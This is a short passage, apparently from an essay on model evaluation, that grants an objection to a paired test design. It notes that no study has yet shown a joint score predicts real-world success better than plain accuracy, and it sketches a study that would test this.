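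The objection does set a fair standard for the paired design. A joint score is useful to the doctor only if it predicts success in new cases better than ordinary accuracy does, and none of these studies has shown that. Researchers could test this by giving a group of models both kinds of test, then giving them unfamiliar tasks from real work and comparing how well each score predicted the results.
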